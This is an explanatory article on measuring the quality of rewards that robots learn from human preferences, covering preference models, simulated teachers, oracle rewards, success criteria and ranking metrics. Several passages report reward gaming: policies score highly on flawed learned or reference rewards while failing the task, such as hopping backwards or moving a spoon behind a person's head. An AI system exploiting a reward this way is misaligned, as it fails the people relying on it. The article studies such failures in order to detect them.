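# Measuring the quality of rewards that robots learn from human preferences

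## How a robot learns a reward from preferences, and what there is to measure

Preference-based reward learning trains a robot without anyone first writing a formula for good performance. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the robot and picks the better one in each pair. Software fits a scoring function to those choices, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores highly. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action, and the reward is the number that scores each step.

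Many tasks are easier to recognise than to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A designer would have to write the reward for either task as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function usually allows behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. With a learned reward, the designer doesn't have to write that function, but the reward is only an estimate based on a few hundred or a few thousand human choices, and people watch only a small part of the policy's training. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment, and only the learned reward scored the rest.

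### The training loop

Their system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward predicted by a neural network called the reward model. In the second, the system takes pairs of segments from the recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long in all of their experiments, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better segment, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared, and the system discards the pairs that can't be compared. In the third, the reward model trains on every judgement collected so far. Its new predictions change what the policy learns, and the system takes the next pairs from the changed policy's behaviour.

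Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 answers worked nearly as well as training on the simulator's own reward.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, describes the same loop as two alternating steps, agent learning and reward learning. It replaces the person with a simulated teacher, a program that answers each comparison using a known reward.

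### From choices to numbers

A comparison tells the software which clip is better, whereas the policy needs a number for every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that explains the results of pairwise contests by giving each contestant a score. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Here the contestants are segments, and the score of a segment is the sum of its predicted rewards. For segments A and B and a learned reward $\hat r$,

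$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r_t\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r_t\right) + \exp\left(\sum_{t \in B} \hat r_t\right)}$$

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the same quantity as the logistic function of the difference between the two sums.

Suppose two clips each show an arm reaching for a cup in four steps. The reward model gives the steps of clip A the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which sum to 2.0. It gives clip B 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

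Training compares such predictions with the actual answers by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0; if the person called the clips equal, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose A, and about 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total loss, which raises the predicted rewards in the clips people chose and lowers them in the clips they rejected.

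Human judges fit this model imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the better clip is. Knox and colleagues object to using the sum of rewards. If a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, two clips of two steps each both sum to −2, even if the robot heads straight for the goal in one and wanders off in the other. The formula gives each clip an even chance of being chosen, but most viewers would favour the direct route. Knox and colleagues proposed scoring each clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, which predicted human choices in a grid-world game better than the sum did. A reward model can therefore be wrong because it makes wrong assumptions about how judges choose, even with careful judges and plenty of clips.

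### Four stages at which to measure

The reward changes while the policy trains, so a measurement needs a date. Four stages are worth naming.

*Before policy training*, the reward model has at most a first batch of comparisons to learn from. In the original loop, these compare clips from a randomly initialised policy. Lee and colleagues point out that such a policy visits few situations and does nothing coherent, so a teacher can convey little by comparing its clips. PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms they benchmark, therefore first trains the policy to seek out varied situations, without a task, and then collects comparisons.

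In *early joint training*, answers arrive quickly and the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Such a reward is called non-stationary, because the same action in the same state can earn a different reward an hour later. In *late joint training*, answers arrive less often. Christiano and colleagues let the rate of questions fall in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. By then the policy behaves in ways that the early clips never showed. After joint training, the *frozen reward* no longer changes, and anyone can use it to train a new policy from scratch.

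One of their experiments shows how much the timing of the questions can matter. They fitted the reward only to questions from the start of training, then kept training the policy. In the video game Pong, the reward captured only the part of the game visible in early play. This sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

Some recent projects have no joint stages. They first train a large video-language reward model, which scores how well a robot is doing from a video and a written instruction, and then use it unchanged. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained such a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot body. Part of the training uses pairwise comparisons, though the software builds these itself, for instance by pairing a successful recording with a failed one or playing a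 recording backwards. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies using Robometer and other frozen models as rewards, and judged the outcomes from simulator data that those models never received. Only the checks before policy training and those on the frozen reward apply to such projects.

### Reward, return and success

A reward function scores each step of an attempt, and the return is the sum of those rewards. The same attempt can have different returns under the learned reward and the oracle reward. The oracle reward is the function that an evaluator treats as the truth, usually the simulator's own, and the return it gives is called the true return. An attempt succeeds if it passes a stated test, such as the drawer being open far enough, and fails otherwise. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

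These numbers can diverge completely. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to more than 52,000 synthetic comparisons on three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the oracle reward, then scored both policies in all three ways.

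| Task | Policy | Return under learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | trained on learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | oracle-trained | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | trained on learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | oracle-trained | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | trained on learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | oracle-trained | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

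Anyone comparing the policies only by their return under the learned reward would have picked the worse one every time. In the feeding task, a policy can also have a true return below zero even though it succeeds in 60% of attempts, because the oracle reward depends on more than whether the attempt succeeds.

### Where a poor result comes from

When a policy performs badly, the fault may lie in the reward, the algorithm that optimised it, or the data behind it, and the policy's results don't separate the three. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that policy results are sensitive to the choice of optimiser and to chance in the environment. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that they also depend on exploration, policy network design and how attempts restart.

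The usual precaution is to hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the reward. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this across 75 simulated manipulation tasks, training every policy from scratch with the same version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the 19 tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, even the simulator's own reward produced only 31% success, so a learned reward that scores 20% there should be compared with 31% rather than 100%. In the same experiments, Robometer's reward reached 5.5% success on the 50 tasks of another benchmark, Meta-World. Yet Liang and colleagues used Robometer to raise a real robot arm's success on one task from 20% to 85%, with an algorithm that steers a policy already trained on robot data. The tasks and robots differ as well, so the gap between 5.5% and 85% does not measure the effect of the algorithm, but it does show that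 neither result depends on the reward alone.

Scoring both the disappointing policy and an oracle-trained policy with the learned reward helps to tell a bad reward from a failed optimiser. If the oracle-trained policy scores higher, the optimiser failed to find behaviour that the learned reward rates more highly. If the disappointing policy scores higher, the reward is at fault. Tien and colleagues ran this check, and the table above shows that on all three tasks the learned reward gave the higher score to the bad policy that had been trained on it.

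The cause of a bad reward may still lie in the data. In almost all the feeding recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so there was very little to distinguish "a smaller distance" from "a smaller signed difference in position". The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the head, and the trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

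A robot's good results can also hide errors in its learned reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who ranks three reachable states A over B over C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A, as the user wants. But if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

### Why different rewards can share a best policy

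Two rewards can have very different values and still make the same behaviour optimal, so checking whether the learned reward's values match the oracle's is no substitute for evaluating policies.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. If every reward is multiplied by 10, every return is too, so the policies keep their order. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that all attempts have the same length. For example, adding 5 per step to a 200-step task raises every return by 1,000.

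When attempts vary in length, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best. In the earlier task, which gives −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal, the best policy finishes fast. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the robot receives +1 for every step it delays, so the best policy never finishes. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards, because the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the fitted reward's zero point is an accident of training. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a fix that treats a finished attempt as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of exactly zero. Christiano and colleagues gave all their attempts a fixed length because an early ending would have leaked information about the task, and they rescaled the learned rewards to an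 average of zero.

The third change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let Φ be higher the closer the gripper is to the cup, and set γ to 1. The robot then gains a bonus for each centimetre of approach and pays it back for each centimetre of retreat. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be zero in terminal states, so all completed attempts from the same start receive the same total adjustment and their order stands. In tasks without an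 end, a γ below 1 shrinks the final term towards zero, with the same effect. A task that simply stops the clock after a fixed number of steps meets neither condition, and there shaping can tilt the choice of policy.

Gleave and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies whatever the starting states and the physics of the environment. When γ is below 1, the definition also covers added constants, because they are a special case of shaping.

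Without such a definition, an error measure can rate a useless reward above a good one. Suppose the oracle gives 1 on the last step of a successful 200-step attempt and 0 on every other step. A candidate reward equal to ten times the oracle minus 3 has exactly the same best policy, but its mean squared error over a successful attempt is about 9.1. A candidate that always gives 0 has an error of only 0.005, although it gives the robot nothing to learn from.

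Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons between whole attempts leave some potential shaping undetermined, along with the reward for anything the robot can never reach. The scale of the reward can be recovered only because people are inconsistent. The model infers the size of a difference in reward from how often judges disagree about it, so judges who never erred would reveal only an ordering.

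Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but an algorithm may find it faster with one than with another. Christiano and colleagues saw this difference on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They asked their judges to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and the policy trained on those human answers clearly beat one trained on synthetic answers computed from the task's true reward.

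## Choosing what counts as the truth: an oracle reward, task success or human judgement

An evaluator first has to decide what the learned reward should agree with, usually an oracle reward, a test of whether the robot completed the task, or the judgement of people who watch it. These can conflict on the same attempt. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared animated clips of a robot, with each clip's true return displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A learned reward that agreed with the volunteers on those pairs would count as wrong under the oracle reward.

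### The oracle reward

An evaluator can use an oracle reward only if someone has written one and the evaluator can read the quantities it depends on, such as the exact position of every object. This usually means working in a simulator. The oracle reward can then be used to score every step of every attempt with almost no effort, and it can separate a near miss from an attempt that never came close, whereas a success test counts both as failures.

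An oracle reward lets a simulated teacher answer thousands of comparisons immediately, and the evaluator can score the trained policy with the same function. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref this way because human judges are too slow for benchmarking and nobody can directly observe a person's reward function.

The oracle reward doesn't measure anything its designer left out. For example, a robot that moves forward at the right speed while flailing its arms may lose no reward.

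### Simulated teachers, perfect and imperfect

The simplest simulated teacher adds up the oracle reward over each clip and always picks the higher sum. Earlier work had relied on this perfect teacher, which Lee and colleagues call unrealistic. Their replacement, SimTeacher, handles each pair of clips in four steps:

1. If both clips' sums fall below a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the sums differ by less than an equal threshold, it calls the clips equally good.
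3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with the odds given by the formula below.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^B_t\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two added parameters, β and γ. H is the number of steps in a clip and r is the oracle reward. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. The teacher chooses at random when β is 0 and always picks the better clip in the limit as β goes to infinity. γ makes earlier steps in the clip count for less, as if the viewer remembered mostly the ending.

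B-Pref defines six teachers. The perfect teacher has unlimited β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero, and each of the other five changes one of these settings.

| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | always picks the higher sum |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs at random, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
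| Equal | equal threshold above 0 | calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mostly by the end of the clip |

The Skip and Equal thresholds are a tenth of the average clip's total reward under the current policy, so they rise as the robot improves. If attempts last 1,000 steps and currently average a total reward of 400, the average 50-step clip has a reward of 20 and the threshold is 2. The Myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step clip about 0.6% as much weight as the last.

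Stoc makes fewer errors when the gap between two clips' summed oracle rewards is larger. If the sums are 2 and 1, it picks the worse clip 27% of the time; if they are 6 and 1, it does so less than 1% of the time. Mistake picks the worse clip 10% of the time in both cases. Stoc's error rate also depends on the scale of the oracle reward. With β fixed at 1, its choices are close to random on a task with tiny rewards and close to perfect on one with large rewards, so its results on two tasks may reflect very different amounts of noise.

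Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their version of the original preference-learning loop, with these teachers. Their main score compares a policy's return with that of an oracle-trained policy, though on Meta-World they used the success rate. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, and often badly with Mistake and Stoc. Testing only with Oracle, the perfect teacher, would have missed this weakness. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal gave better results than Oracle, which has to name a winner even if the two clips barely differ.

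An error rate of one in ten may also be too low. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to label pairs and found that up to 40% of its labels were wrong, so it also tested scripted teachers that flip 20%, 30% or 40% of their answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) altered 16% or 28% of the labels and gave its scripted users different preferences, so that some of their disagreements reflected taste rather than error.

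Adding noise to a simulated teacher's answers doesn't make them reflect anything the oracle reward omits. All six B-Pref teachers base their answers on the same function that later scores the policy, so a method can pass all six tests and still fail with people who care about something that function leaves out.

### Task success

A success rate needs no oracle reward, so it can also be used on a real robot. It measures whether the robot did the job, which is what a user is most likely to ask. But it needs a definition of success precise enough for two people to apply it and get the same answer.

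An instruction like "put the cube in the container" doesn't specify exactly what counts as success. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a definition for an industrial arm. The correct object must be resting inside the intended container before the deadline, and must stay there for a set interval after the gripper has let go, with no disqualifying event. Each condition rules out something that a looser test would count as success, such as placing the wrong cube or leaving the cube hanging from the gripper above the container.

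How long the success condition must hold can by itself change the measured success rate considerably. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the condition holds at any moment, even if the robot lifts the object and then drops it. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) requires the robot to hold a spatula stably after lifting it. Suppose that in 20 attempts a robot lifts and holds the spatula 12 times, lifts and drops it 5 times, and fails to lift it 3 times. Its success rate is 85% by the first rule and 60% by the second.

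Numerical tolerances help define success where the task allows them. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a reaching attempt succeeds if the tip of the arm stays within 10 cm of each of three targets throughout the final second. A simulated humanoid must move for 16 seconds without falling, keep its base at least 0.60 m high, and average at least 0.5 m/s. A policy passes if at least 16 of its 20 attempts succeed. This last rule discards information, because a policy that succeeds 16 times and one that succeeds 20 times both simply pass.

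A success criterion can include disqualifying events, so that an attempt fails if the robot does damage on the way to a good final state. In the human-video study, a pouring attempt fails if the robot spills beads while picking up the bowl, even if most of them end up in the right place. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) has a task in which the robot must lift a jelly, return it and release it without damaging it at any point.

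*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that an evaluation should state its time limits and how it treats retries, aborted attempts and human help. A robot that succeeds on 68% of its first tries will succeed about 90% of the time if it may try twice and the tries are independent. But if a task has five stages and the robot completes each stage it reaches 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task only 59% of the time.

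Even a careful test records only whether each attempt succeeded. *RoboEval* (2025) points out that two policies can have the same success rate even though one moves smoothly and the other erratically. The test must also be separate from training. *SOLE-R1* and *LLMs as MDP Designers* both reserve their success signals for evaluation. If the signal is also used to train the policy or to choose which version of it to keep, a high success rate is weaker evidence that the learned reward works.

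### Human judgement

People can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. To use their judgement, an evaluator needs a clear question, recordings that show the relevant events, and raters who don't know which method produced which clip. Schaffer and colleagues propose having raters label synchronised video without seeing the method or the reward's score.

People's judgements still depend on the instructions they receive. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared 50 pairs of clips after different kinds of training. Teaching them a particular model of preference made their choices fit that model better. Teaching the regret model, Knox and colleagues' alternative to summing rewards, also led more often to learned rewards that produced near-optimal behaviour. Two groups of raters with different training can therefore give different verdicts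 on the same reward, so a report should include what the evaluators told them.

Raters also miss whatever the camera misses, such as the force with which a gripper presses on an arm.

### When the oracle reward is wrong

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested how well the measures that come with robot benchmarks match what people see. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward as program code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the result. None of the methods it compares fits a reward to human choices. One of them, R*, refits the numbers in its code to comparisons between segments of behaviour, but programs written by a language model make those comparisons. The study therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of rewards learned from human preferences, but it also examines the reference rewards that ship with the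 simulators, which other researchers use as oracles.

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether the robot completed the task and, for all but one group of tasks, how natural its behaviour looked. The two raters' judgements had a Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. These figures come from only the clips that both people rated, 24 for completion and 17 for naturalness.

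The next table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' own scores, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | arm handling objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | simple movement and reaching | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | arm assisting a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
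| HumanoidBench | humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weakest correlations have different explanations. The one on Assistax is partly due to raters' mistakes. They were more generous than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench the fault lies mainly with the reward, which is given for upright forward motion that raters didn't accept as walking or crawling, so they were much harsher than the benchmark.

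Besides the difference in tasks, part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.26 may come from comparing a success test with a reward. Meta-World's benchmark score comes from a success flag, which counts if it switches on for at least one step, while the HumanoidBench score in this comparison is the reference reward itself.

Of 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee natural movement. This result alone doesn't show that high scores go with strange movement, though, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on this benchmark were at the bottom of the scale. To check whether reinforcement learning had found odd solutions only by chance, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable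 reference reward.

In Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Two raters, both of whom co-wrote the paper, are too few to establish how people in general judge naturalness. The backward hop is a clearer case, since few people would call it walking. A simulated teacher that answered from that reference reward would have little basis for preferring walking to the hop. A learned reward could then match the oracle perfectly and still have the same loophole.

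### Completing the task and doing it as asked

A person may care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it succeeds. They may want the mug on the table and also want the robot to hold it by the handle. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark that scores task success and manner separately. It has 312 tasks and 37 preferences of three kinds: how the robot moves (slowly, or away from the stove), which skill it uses (pushing an object instead of lifting it), and which objects suit a described user.

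The success rate counts completed tasks as usual. For preferences, each attempt gets a label d of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and preference satisfaction is

$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n\, d_n$$

where N is the number of attempts and $G_n$ is 1 if attempt n completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A robot that grasps the mug neatly by its handle and then drops it earns nothing.

A policy can score almost perfectly on task success and still satisfy preferences poorly. Li and colleagues tested π0.5, a pretrained policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, without training it on the preferences. With motion preferences, it completed the task in 97.5% of attempts, but its satisfaction score was 24.4%. With skill preferences, the figures were 100% and 25.0%.

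For preferences about objects, both figures were 19.1%. A robot that chooses the wrong object also fails the task, so the second score adds no information. Measuring the two separately is useful when a robot can reach the same goal in acceptable and unacceptable ways.

The benchmark turns preferences into rules that software can check, in some cases by using a vision-language model to inspect images. This makes the scores repeatable, but it excludes any preference that people can't put into words or measure automatically. The tests also ran only in simulation. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were for a household, giving an average of 8.35 out of 10. This supports the choice of preferences more than the scoring of each attempt.

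### A rule for choosing

An oracle reward is suitable for comparing reward-learning methods in simulation, as long as the comparison includes at least one teacher that gives wrong answers. To find out whether a robot does its job, researchers should use a success test written before the trials begin. If how the robot does the job also matters, that needs a separate score, from blind human ratings or from a rule that people have checked. Whichever standard researchers choose, they should watch the attempts it scores highest before using it to judge a learned reward. If people wouldn't accept those attempts, the standard needs to be repaired first.

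## Testing the reward on held-out behaviour before training a policy

The easiest way to test a learned reward is to score held-out rollouts with it, without training a policy. A rollout is one recorded attempt by a policy, and held-out rollouts are ones that nobody used to fit the reward. The evaluator compares the reward model's scores with a chosen standard. The test needs only a computer and a labelled set of rollouts, so the evaluator can repeat it for every version of the reward.

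Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, built a held-out test set because running reinforcement learning on a real robot for every reward they wanted to compare was impractical. It has 250 rollouts, 50 for each of five tabletop tasks, half from one pretrained policy and half from another. People scored each rollout from 0 (no real progress) to 1 (task completed) in steps of 0.2. The set includes failures and half-finished attempts as well as successes. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a reward can score well on those even if it can't detect failures.

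The split between training and held-out data should also keep all clips from the same attempt on one side. Two clips from the same attempt show the same objects in the same places, so fitting a reward to one and testing it on the other can overstate how well the reward works on new attempts.

### Several measures for the same four attempts

Suppose a person and a learned reward have each scored four attempts to pour beads from a cup into a box.

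| Attempt | What happens | Human credit | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the cup stays on the table | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | the cup tilts, but the beads miss the box | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| C | most of the beads land in the box | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | all of the beads land in the box | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The example is invented, but attempt B resembles a real case. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues describe a failed pour with a human credit of 0.4, for which Robometer's prediction rose to 0.77 because of the cup's motion alone.

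The common measures give these results:

| Measure | Result | Perfect result | Result if every learned score were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| AUROC for success | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.27 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Mean preference loss | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the learned score orders the same way as the person. Four attempts, A to D, make six pairs. The learned score orders four of them correctly, but it places B above C and D when the person places B below both, so its accuracy is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random guessing would average 0.5.

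*Kendall's tau* is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Like other rank correlations, it runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. If there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two measures contain the same information, and an accuracy of 0.67 is equivalent to a tau of 0.33.

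*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. D, the only full success, scores above A and C but below B, so the AUROC is 2/3. Attempt C nearly succeeded but counts as a plain failure here. A single AUROC over all failures can also be high even when the reward always accepts one kind of failure.

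AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a robot that stops when its reward model's score indicates success needs one. In the example, any threshold low enough to accept D also accepts B. Liang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a rival model's scores both as the reward and as the signal to end an attempt. The model often gave its top score to attempts at the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, so those attempts ended early and counted as successes in training.

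*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the learned score $\hat r_i$ and the label $r_i$ over N attempts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat r_i - r_i\right|$$

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses mean absolute error with progress labels from 1 to 5, so an error below 1 means that the model's scores are within one level of the labels on average. Like mean squared error, it only makes sense if scores and labels share a scale. In the pouring example, scores equal to half the human credits would keep all four attempts in the right order but give an error of 0.28.

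*Log-likelihood* measures how probable the human choices are under the learned reward. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to held-out comparisons, and its negative average is the cross-entropy loss that training minimises. If each learned score in the example is the sum of an attempt's rewards, the mean loss over the six pairs is 0.60. A reward that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.69.

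Unlike accuracy, this loss depends on how confident the predictions are. Multiplying all the scores by 10 lowers it to 0.55, because the four correct predictions become more certain. Multiplying them by 100 raises it to 4.0, because the formula then gives C and D almost no chance of beating B. Neither change affects the order of the attempts or which policy is best. The loss is useful for comparing versions of one model that share a scale, but two models with different scales need rescaling first.

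All these measures need one score per attempt, but a reward model usually gives one per frame. Liang and colleagues rank attempts by the last frame's score, while Thiruvenkadam and colleagues average over the attempt because policy training adds up the rewards at every step. These two methods can rank attempts differently. Suppose a successful attempt scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 over four frames, and one that ends with a dropped object scores 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The successful attempt scores higher on the last frame, by 1.0 to 0.3, but the failed one has the higher average, by 0.6 to 0.4. Summing the scores also favours longer recordings when the scores are positive. The best summary is the one that matches how the policy will receive the reward.

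### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned Kendall's tau into a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes the pairs that the person has compared, orders each pair by its return under the reward, and computes

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

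P counts the pairs on which the two orderings agree, and Q the pairs on which they conflict. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the pairs that are tied only in the person's judgement. Statisticians call this version tau-b. It doesn't require an oracle reward or a comparison for every possible pair.

Without ties, the coefficient equals plain tau, so in the pouring example it is 0.33. If the reward model rounds every score down to a multiple of 0.2, attempts B, C and D all get 0.6 and only A has a different score. P is then 3, Q is 0 and X₀ is 3, so the coefficient rises to 3/√18, or 0.71. Plain tau, which keeps all six pairs in the denominator, rises to 0.50. Accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 if a tie counts as an error, and AUROC stays at 0.67. Two of the measures improve even though rounding only removed information. Some reward models, including RoboReward,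 output only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so anyone comparing one with a finer-grained model should state how the comparison treats ties.

Muslimani and colleagues also proved that, in tasks without an end, positive rescaling and potential shaping leave the coefficient unchanged if the attempts start from the same state or distribution of states. Shaping can reverse the order of attempts that start from different states, so an evaluator should compare recordings that begin with the objects in similar places.

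The coefficient can also be calculated with gambles included, which reveals errors that no ranking of single attempts would show. In one of the paper's examples, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person might well prefer the parked car. That person and the reward both rank driving safely best and crashing worst, so the coefficient for the three single outcomes is 1. Adding the gamble makes six pairs, one of them in conflict, and lowers the coefficient to 0.67. Only the comparison between the gamble and staying parked shows that the crash penalty is too small to match the person's preferences.

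A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a smooth version of the coefficient to train rewards. It applies the hyperbolic tangent to the difference between the two returns in each pair, which limits each pair's loss to between 0 and 2. The usual cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled comparisons can dominate it. On three simulated tasks, rewards trained this way matched or beat those trained with cross-entropy. Because this method trains the reward to score well on the coefficient, a high coefficient on the training comparisons is weak evidence of quality, and only held-out comparisons can test the reward.

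### Why a reward can follow progress and still approve bad execution

Value-order correlation, or VOC, is a popular measure because it requires no human labels. The evaluator runs the reward model on the frames of a video of a successful attempt and computes the rank correlation between predicted progress and time. If five successive frames score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, only the second and third are out of order, and the correlation is 0.9. Some researchers use the Pearson correlation instead, which also depends on how evenly the scores rise.

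In a successful demonstration, progress and elapsed time rise together, so a model that merely counted frames would have a perfect VOC. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, separated the two by also playing demonstrations backwards. On a reversed video, a good reward should fall as the task comes undone. They then checked with Kendall's tau whether each model ranked successful rollouts above failed ones. These are average results for three reward models on the Meta-World tasks:

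| Reward model | VOC | Score on reversed videos | Kendall's tau, successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward (4B) | 0.79 | −0.81 | 0.14 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

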